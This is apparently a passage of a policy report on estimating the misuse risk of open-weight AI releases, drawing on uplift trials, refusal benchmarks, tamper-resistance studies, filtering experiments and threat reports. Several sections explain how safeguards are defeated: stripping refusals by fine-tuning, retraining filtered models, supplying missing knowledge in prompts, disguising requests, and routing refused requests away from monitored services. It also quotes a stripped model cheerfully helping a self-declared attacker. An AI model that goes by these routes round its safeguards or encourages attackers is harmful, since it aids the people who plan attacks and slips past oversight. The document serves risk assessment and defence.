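The success rate at least doubles in every row, but the required sample grows almost thirtyfold from top to bottom. Active Site's trial was about the right size for the first row, but its participants' success rates were closer to those in the second. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a much stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new claims, which would raise the required sample in the second row to about 730 people per group.

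A result of zero successes can also be misleading. If none of 77 participants succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8% at 95% confidence. That is higher than the 3% success rate of attackers who used the model in the earlier worked example, where the release added one successful attack every five years.

METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, a trial able to detect a rise from 5% to 10% would cost nearly $11 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because many costs don't grow with the number of participants. Researchers can also learn more from a small trial by measuring progress through each step, as Active Site did. The Los Alamos team argues that uplift studies should aim to describe in detail how AI changes what people do, rather than aim for statistical power. Such descriptions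 would help designers of safeguards, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights still needs to know roughly how large the effect is.

### What a trial result implies about attacks

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the risk of a disaster before and after the laboratory results came out. The median forecaster initially put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%. This estimate included outbreaks caused by laboratory accidents. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

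The forecasters also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. Given that result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. It makes sense that the risk rose by less than the uplift, because novices are only one source of such outbreaks and face other obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill. The exact numbers are guesses, and the forecasters' individual estimates initially varied by a factor of more than 100.

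Timing is a particular problem for open weights. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run. METR suggests holding large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between, so that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later trial shows more uplift than expected. As METR acknowledges, this works only if the developer can reverse the release. The developer of an open-weight model can't, so it would need the trial result before publishing or would have to leave a wide margin for what the trial might show.

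## How far should built-in safeguards lower the estimate?

A developer that has to publish before any trial results come in may argue that the model's safeguards make up for the uncertainty. Only safeguards in the weights come with the download. The main ones are refusal training, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and "unlearning", which is further training to suppress something the model already knows. A developer can publish a separate filter alongside the weights, but anyone who runs the model can leave it off.

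A safeguard lowers s′, the chance that an attempt with the model succeeds, but only for people who still have the safeguard:

s′ = (1 − c) × k + c × r

Here k is the chance of success with the safeguard intact, r is the chance with it removed, and c is the share of attempts that use a copy without it. In the earlier worked example, ten people a year attempted serious harm, and the model raised their chance of success from 1% to 3%. Suppose 3% is the chance without safeguards, and refusals lower it to 1.5%. If every attempt used the intact model, the release would add 0.05 successful attacks a year instead of 0.2, a cut of 75%. If 80% of attempts used a copy without the safeguard, the overall chance of success, s′, would be 2.7% and the release would add 0.17 successful attacks a year, a cut of only 15%.

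Developers have tended to publish evidence about k, but c matters at least as much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* notes that earlier open-weight releases estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts.

### What a refusal rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of dangerous requests that a model declines. SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, has published the broadest comparison of refusal rates for biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 questions written by 15 specialists with doctorates. A model should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless even when they touch on a dangerous subject. The researchers put each question to each of 52 models ten times.

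| Model | Access | Dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Hosted | 67.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open-weight | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open-weight | 37.1% |
| GLM 5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | 5.6% |

No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous requests. Some hosted models also did badly, with Google's Gemini 2.5 series refusing only about one in ten. Caution also led to refusals of harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered just 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%.

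BioTIER counts a block by the provider's service as a refusal, so hosted models' scores partly reflect filters that wouldn't be included in a release of the weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 45.5% to 73.5% within weeks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the change to new blocking in Google's service. If Google published the model's weights, that blocking wouldn't apply to people running the model on their own hardware.

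BioTIER measures whether a model gives the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer is correct or usable. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, but some of those answers could have misled a beginner. An average can also hide a gap in a model's safeguards. One unnamed topic accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous questions that the four most cautious models answered.

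The questions were also direct, whereas an attacker can disguise a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents biology tasks with concealed hazards. Leading models missed many of the hazards and refused a good deal of routine research. One task in *ABC-Bench* (2026) hid an attempt to evade DNA order screening. Leading OpenAI and Anthropic models detected the attempt and refused, while the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 refused little on any of the benchmark's tasks. Refusals can be just as weak in cybersecurity. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

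Refusals can also distort tests of what a model knows, as they did for gpt-oss. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the Beam model with 12 open models, using BioTIER and several tests of biological knowledge. Three of the knowledge tests count any response that doesn't match the reference answer as wrong, including a refusal. An evaluator who took a low score on these tests as ignorance, and then lowered the risk estimate further because the model refuses, would count the same safeguard twice.

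### How easily people can remove refusals

Even a perfect refusal rate would be evidence only about k. To estimate c, an evaluator has to know how hard the refusals are to remove. RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found their capabilities comparable to those of leading models. Steph Guerra, who led the work, described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost" and judged that many capable actors could do it. Her description doesn't include a price or success rate, so an evaluator can't derive a value for c from it, but it suggests that c is high for anyone with technical skill.

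The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that stripping refusals from the largest models is uncertain and can make them perform worse. OpenAI's researchers stripped gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of performance, but they had better tools than most attackers. An evaluator can reasonably lower r if tests show that the available stripped copies perform worse than the original, though better copies may appear later.

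Most developers of open-weight models haven't published evidence of this kind. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Measuring how long a safeguard lasts

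Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by training the model on the subject it is supposed to avoid and recording how much training restores the ability. They usually measure that training in steps, each a single update to the weights from a small batch of examples, or in tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. According to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, refusal training fails within a few steps, while a method designed to withstand tampering lasts for hundreds.

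People who design a defence often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more. But when other researchers attack these defences, the most that any is known to have withstood is several hundred steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. This gap makes sense because a safeguard is only as durable as its performance against the best attack. If three attacks succeed after 300, 2,000 and 9,000 steps, the safeguard's durability is at most 300 steps, and a fourth attack could lower that further.

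The number of steps is also a poor guide to the time and money required. *Open Technical Problems* points out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, which is probably why it is so easy to remove. If a model never learned the dangerous material, a user would have to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

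The researchers used a language model to list terms that suggest harmful content. They kept every document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of the total. The strongest version of the filter removed all the rest. In a gentler version, a second, smaller AI model reviewed the flagged documents from the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

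The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless stand-in questions from a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on that test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also used a version in which the model couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

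The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards added after training had lasted. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or roughly $150 at the rental price that Wei and colleagues assumed for their hacking tests. Someone with RAND's amateur budget of $1,000 could have continued past 10,000 steps.

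The durability result also depended on the attack. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) attacked the same models under a different set-up and found that the advantage of filtering disappeared, though they limit this finding to their own runs and computing budget. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. An evaluator can still credit filtering with keeping dangerous knowledge out of the released model, but shouldn't count on that protection to last 10,000 steps.

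Users can also get around filtering without retraining the model, by supplying the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the summary along with each question. Adding a second safeguard, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful subjects, blocked these answers, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.

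How much this matters depends on who finds the information. The researchers observe that a person with a search tool could read the same papers without the model, so the model might add little. But a novice may not understand a paper that a model can explain. Human experts are better than beginners at finding answers online, and *Open Technical Problems* suggests that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poorer research assistant, though nobody had tested that directly in large models. For now, it seems fair to lower the estimate for filtering mainly when the knowledge is hard to find, or when a novice wouldn't know to look for it.

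Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to build on filtering, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. As well as filtering out medical text, they periodically trained their models to do worse on some of it. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model's performance on such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

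The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million tokens of further training, and the filtered model in *DETER* resisted 0.10 million. The two studies used different subjects, models and definitions of recovery, so the figures can't be compared. An evaluator who applied a durability figure from one study to another model could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Filtering in released models

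Results from models that people use are less encouraging. In training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, after removing both models' refusals in the same way. gpt-oss scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, although it should have scored lower if halving the data had worked.

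This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed nearly everything it flagged. Half the documents on a subject will still contain most of the important facts, since many documents repeat them. OpenAI's researchers also suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on the missing data.

Cybersecurity is probably harder to filter than biology, because the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write it. The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to filter it from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and said it would release with open weights. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot found that hacking material had got into two later phases of training, one based on text and the other on practice tasks, and removed it from both while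 keeping general coding.

The filtered K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The Indian Express reports that the filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledges the model can find security flaws but says other available advanced models do it better.

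Filtering therefore lowered the model's score by about a tenth. If the filtered model's failures were random, a second attempt at each task would raise 81% to about 96%, and filtering would lose most of its benefit against an attacker who can retry. If it consistently fails at the hardest tasks, the benefit could be larger than it looks. The two scores don't show which is true. They also come from unmodified models, so they don't show how much of the gap an attacker could close by training K3.1 Pro on public hacking exercises.

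### Which attackers to credit a safeguard against

An evaluator can apply this evidence by crediting a safeguard only for classes of attacker who can neither undo it nor obtain a copy in which someone else has undone it. For every other class, the evaluator sets c to 1 and uses the success rate without the safeguard. The table applies this rule to the four types of user that Tse and colleagues describe. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

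| Attacker | Credit for refusal training | Credit for filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | None once a working stripped copy is public | Some, until someone publishes a retrained copy |
| Skilled developers | None | A little, if retraining takes data or expertise they lack |
| Professional teams | None | Very little |
| Well-resourced actors | None | None |

Refusal training should lower the estimate by almost nothing, because copies of models with that training removed are already so common. Filtering pathogen research out of the training data may protect against novices for longer, because fewer people have a reason to retrain a model on that research and publish the retrained model. But a single release of such a model, as in METR's example of a biology start-up, would end that protection.

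Some would-be attackers act on impulse and would give up after a few refusals, so the rule may be too strict for them. Guerra thinks safeguards might stop a lone actor, though not a sophisticated state. An evaluator with evidence that many novices wouldn't look for a copy with the safeguards removed could set c below 1 for that class. But the people most likely to complete a biological attack have to persist for months, and searching for such a copy is a small part of that work.

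The biggest models are a partial exception, because the cost of running them keeps some novices from using them, whether or not the safeguards have been removed. An evaluator should account for this by lowering the estimated number of attempts with the model, not by crediting the safeguards. The effect will shrink if computing gets cheaper or a hosting company offers a version with the safeguards removed.

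Any credit given for a safeguard also needs an expiry date. *Tamper resistance is a moving target* argues that as AI agents take over the engineering, an attacker will need money more than expertise to undo a safeguard. A class of attackers that can't remove a safeguard on release day may be able to a year later, using the same weights and a better AI assistant.

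## What is known about how many people would try?

Capability scores, uplift trials and refusal rates are evidence about whether an attempt would succeed. A developer also needs the base rate of attempts, which is pₐ in the formula for added risk. If the model doesn't change that rate and the true rate is a tenth of what the developer assumed, the added risk is also a tenth of the estimate.

Nobody has measured what share of people who download open-weight models try to misuse them. The available evidence comes from misuse caught by providers of hosted models, past attacks, and the few traces that open-weight users leave.

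### What hosted providers catch

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The figure covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic doesn't break it down by type of harm or give the number of users, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. Some of the bans were mistakes. Users made about 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

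The number of accounts can also be far above or far below the number of people using them. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that operators affiliated with Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities into Alibaba's own models. The reseller's relay that produced the orthopoxvirus grant application was a single account that served more than a dozen customers.

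The same report describes five cases of potential misuse of Claude for biological weapons, which Anthropic believes is the first such evidence any private company has published about its own platform. In one case, a researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mostly clerical. Another researcher built an atlas of venom toxins with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. A third redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, so the five cases may include no attempted biological attacks.

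Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so a developer can't use them to estimate how many people would try. Anthropic also systematically searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Some had notable dual-use potential, but most were ordinary civilian biology. A developer can't learn much about lone novices from a search of state institutions, though.

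OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month, for abuses that include scams, hacking and covert propaganda. A network might be three people or 300, so this total doesn't give a rate either. OpenAI found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, without gaining new offensive abilities. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) again presents case studies.

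Google has a somewhat wider view because its Mandiant business investigates break-ins for victims, which can uncover attacks whichever model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments to industrial-scale use of AI. Google also reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first.

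All of these reports omit people the provider didn't notice. The platform behind the chikungunya request, for example, reached Claude through a service that retained no data. The reports probably undercount careful attackers, but totals like the 11.4 million bans greatly overstate how many people are trying to cause mass harm.

### What past attacks can tell a developer

Very few people outside governments have tried to kill large numbers with biological or chemical weapons. The best-known cases are the Rajneeshee cult, which made 751 people ill in Oregon in 1984 by putting salmonella in salad bars, Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* concludes that terrorists since September 11 have experimented only with crude chemical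 and biological weapons, which were not very lethal. Most terrorists choose simpler weapons. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to a study by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian reported in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). The remainder includes stabbings and arson, so the share involving pathogens is much smaller than 20%.

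Suppose, for illustration, that five groups or individuals worldwide make a serious attempt each decade, or one every two years. The world has eight billion people, so at the same rate per person, a million people who downloaded a model would make one attempt every 16,000 years on average.

The earlier worked example assumed that one downloader in 100,000 makes an attempt each year. If that rate applied to everyone in the world, 80,000 people a year would attempt an attack that could kill 1,000, and at the example's unaided success rate of 1%, 800 would succeed. The actual number of such attacks is nowhere near this. The two rates differ by a factor of 160,000, so the choice between them affects the risk estimate far more than whether a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%.

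The historical rate is probably too low for this purpose. The record leaves out plots that nobody discovered and most people who tried and gave up. With only five cases a decade, finding one more would raise the rate by a fifth. People who download a powerful model also have more technical skill than the average person. The rate also comes from a period when most people who wanted such a weapon had good reason to think they would fail.

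Fear can also make an estimate too high. The anthrax letters arrived weeks after September 11 and greatly influenced the Bush administration's thinking. The US then invaded Iraq, partly because its leaders feared that Saddam Hussein might give al-Qaeda weapons of mass destruction, which he turned out not to have.

Cybercrime is much easier to measure because it is common and profitable. A criminal who succeeds will do it again, victims often notice, and an extortionist has to contact the victim. Reported totals are still too low, because some victims pay and tell nobody. Forecasts can be checked within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which AI experts, superforecasters and the public predicted future losses.

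Cybercrime records also show the number of attacks more reliably than the number of attackers. Anthropic describes a French-speaking operator, suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group, who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. Another suspected affiliate broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An analyst could count the second case as one attempt or 200, but neither figure would show how many people were involved. A developer needs to know the number of people to estimate how many new criminals a release might create.

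### Traces of open-weight use

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and within about a week hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that some had gotten the model to explain how to bypass its own limits, while others only had to claim they were protecting their company from password-guessing attacks.

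The forum posts are good evidence of interest, but Axios doesn't link them to any victim. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who described the posts, also said that much of the AI-written malware in circulation wasn't very good. He added that attackers' skill at using AI to expand their operations lagged behind their desire to do so. If he is right, counting interested people would overstate the number of serious attempts. His comments date from June, and attackers may need less skill to use newer models.

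Models with their refusals removed are another piece of indirect evidence, but counts on Hugging Face range from about 8,000 to 29,000, depending on the search. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the right keywords turn up 15,000. All three figures count uploaded models, and one enthusiast can upload dozens.

Download counts can be higher or lower than the number of users, so a developer that used them for Nₐ, the number of people in a class, could be wrong in either direction. A company's servers may download the same model every time they restart, and a curious person may download ten models and never run most of them. But someone can also download a model once and offer it to thousands of people through a website, or share copies on a drive.

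Documented incidents are stronger evidence. The Combating Terrorism Center article on guardrails cites Tech Against Terrorism's tracker of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, though AI didn't necessarily cause them. The article gives one total for all the tools, so that total can't be used as a count of open-weight misuse. It also warns that arrests and prosecutions lag months or years behind the conduct and capture only cases that led to a charge.

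CBS News reported that a separate Tech Against Terrorism study of models found almost no terrorist use. That is mildly reassuring, but private use would leave little for researchers to find. Anthropic learned of the self-hosted model in the Chinese air-defence case only because the same person was using Claude. So for biological weapons and major cyberattacks, the public evidence about open-weight models is mostly evidence of interest and opportunity. The evidence is much firmer for sexual abuse images, because investigators can find the output.

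### People who avoid monitored services

Most of the data comes from hosted services, but their rate of misuse could be lower than the rate among people who download an open-weight model. Suppose a hosted service has ten million users, ten of whom would attempt an attack, and a million people download a similar open-weight model, ten of whom would. The rate is one in a million on the hosted service and one in 100,000 among the downloaders. A developer who applied the hosted rate to the downloaders would expect one attempt instead of ten, even if the provider had caught every attacker on its service.

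People with harmful aims have a good reason to choose open-weight models, since no provider can watch them or cut them off. To avoid Claude's refusals, the developer of the chikungunya platform built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. A later version included a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic would then have seen fewer alarming requests even as the research continued. Attackers could also divert requests to an open-weight model, where no provider would see them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that attackers may use different models at different points in their work.

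But many hostile users haven't avoided hosted services. Former Boko Haram members said the group relied on major frontier systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The Yemeni rocket builders kept using Claude after it had blocked many of their requests. Hosted models have usually been more capable, and they don't require expensive hardware. Careful people with technical skill are probably the most likely to avoid hosted services, and avoidance should grow as open-weight models improve. Nobody has published an estimate of how common it is, so a developer can say that hosted data probably understate the rate of attempted misuse among downloaders, but not by how much.

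### Can a capable model change intent?

In the worked example, attempts doubled once the model made the project look feasible, but there is little evidence on whether this would happen. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into an attempt rate, a success rate and severity, much like the formula for added risk. It describes increases in the success rate as likely or probable for two of the pathways it considers, but expresses less confidence about the attempt rate.

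Open-weight models could increase the number of people who try, because people seldom start projects they think are hopeless. An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares would-be attackers with "vibe coders", people with little programming knowledge who can now build an app by describing it to an AI model, many of whom would never have tried before. The comparison is limited, because many people want an app but very few want to start an epidemic. It fits cybercrime better, since Baker's remark about desire outrunning skill suggests that many people already want to attack on a larger scale and would do so if a model made it easy.

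Whether terrorists would try to use AI to make biological weapons depends largely on what they look for in a weapon. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that they have historically favoured technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. The Combating Terrorism Center article on guardrails mostly agrees, but argues that an open-weight model with its guardrails removed meets these criteria almost perfectly. This is a convincing reason to expect terrorists to use such models, but a weaker reason to expect them to choose biological weapons, because making a pathogen is neither cheap nor reliable even with a model's help. Boko Haram reportedly used AI to improve conventional attacks, which fits the sceptical view. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that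 AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary.

A model might also encourage someone who is wavering. The guardrails article suggests that it could ease their hesitation or take their project seriously over a long conversation. When researchers told a stripped version of Llama 3.1 that they were planning a vehicle attack, it replied, "I'm glad you're giving me advance notice!" and listed 18 points. This shows that such a model will encourage a self-declared terrorist, but not that encouragement has led anyone to attack.

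People's beliefs about AI may matter as much as its capabilities. If would-be attackers become less impressed with models once they use them, as participants in Active Site's laboratory trial did, publicity about dangerous models could draw in people who then give up after a few weeks. In RAND's hacking trial, however, AI seemed to keep some novices going.

Individual cases can't settle whether AI affects people's intent to cause harm. Casper mentions an attack in India in which people consulted models about making substances such as ricin. To know whether AI affected their intent, investigators would have to establish whether those people already had the plan before they consulted the models.

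### Testing estimates against what happens

The Belfer Center paper, published on October 15, 2026, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, which could be used to check some of these judgements. Casper, one of its authors, told the Harvard Gazette that the attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one.

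That expectation would be wrong if the attackers relied on a well-safeguarded hosted model. Someone should decide beforehand which models count as well-safeguarded, because any hosted model will look poorly safeguarded just after it has helped kill more than 50 people. Investigators would also have to identify the model. They could ask a hosted provider for its records, but an attacker who ran a model at home might have wiped the computer. Investigators could therefore record some attacks that used open-weight models as attacks without AI.

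Predictions about how the first attack happens don't directly test how many people try. Years without an attack could mean that few people tried or that many failed. Even if a developer correctly expected one success every five years, there would be a 37% chance of no successes in the first five years. A consistent count of foiled and abandoned plots would help distinguish rare attempts from frequent failures, though police would miss many of the abandoned plots.

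Cyberattacks may provide a quicker test. Casper expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. If one does, and attacks by people with no previous record rise sharply in the following months, that would suggest a lack of ability had been holding them back. If little changes, there may be fewer willing attackers than the forum posts suggest, or defenders may have used the same models to keep up.

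## Does it matter if a similar model is already available, or soon will be?

A developer that can't say how many people would misuse its model may argue that the number doesn't matter. If an equally dangerous open-weight model is already available, attackers can download that one, so publishing another adds almost no risk. The formula for added risk would give zero, because every quantity in it would be the same with and without the release. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss, and so did Thinking Machines Lab when it released Inkling.

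The argument works only if attackers could use the older model just as well as the new one. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined similar reasoning in AI companies' safety policies. Some of these policies allow a company to relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model without them. They point out that the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing by using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

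### Is the older model a real substitute?

Two models can be equally capable at one dangerous task but differ widely at another. AISI found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. But V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, on a simulated attack on a company network. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 in that simulation.

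By those results, V4-Pro is the less dangerous of the two open-weight models, but it is far cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make 38 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2.

A smaller model can also add risk without being more capable, because more people have computers that can run it. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

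A weaker model may succeed at some tasks that a stronger one fails. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested V4-Pro on ten break-in scenarios. V4-Pro did worse than GLM 5.1, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.2, but approached the scenarios differently. An attacker with both models could therefore do more than one with GLM 5.1 alone.

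Models with equal scores may also differ in how easily people can modify them. A model that never learned the material on a biology test isn't a substitute for one that gets the same low score only because it refuses to answer.

### A release as a head start

If no equivalent exists yet but one is on its way, the release gives attackers a head start. The added risk then depends on how long the head start lasts:

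Extra successful attacks = attacks added per year × (months until an equivalent appears ÷ 12)

In the earlier worked example, the release added 0.2 successful attacks a year. If another developer would publish an equally dangerous model four months later anyway, the release adds only about 0.07 attacks in total. People might misuse the released model for years, but after the first four months they could have done the same with the other model.

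A developer can easily be too optimistic about how soon an equivalent model will appear. If one is equally likely to appear in four months or in two years, the average wait is 14 months. The release then adds an expected 0.23 attacks, more than three times what the developer would estimate by assuming a four-month wait.

The release may also speed up other developers. One benefit of open weights, according to Tse and colleagues, is that people can build on them with less computing power, money and time, and rivals get the same savings. If the release brought forward a later model by two months, and that model adds 0.3 attacks a year, the release would add another 0.05 attacks, nearly as much as the four-month head start. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast rivals would have moved without the release.

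A four-month head start probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biological ones. Someone whose biological project takes a year would have the equivalent model for the last eight months anyway, whereas a criminal gang can attack many companies in four months. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

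Defenders lose time when a dangerous model comes out early. AISI describes the gap between hosted and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare. But defenders can use open-weight models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety practices, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't.

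### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, evaluators test an open-weight model, find a hosted model with similar results and count the months between their releases. This lag is a rough estimate of the head start attackers would get if a leading developer of hosted models released the weights of its best model today.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a gap of four months in cyber capability and a longer one in general ability.

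| Evaluator and date | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
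| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber capability | 6–7 |

These figures don't show a steady trend. AISI's cyber gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's figure for October is at the top of AISI's range.

Models a few months apart can also differ greatly in ability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the same lead in months may now mean a bigger difference in ability.

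### The government tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns credit for partial progress. The second, a simulated network attack that AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

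| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
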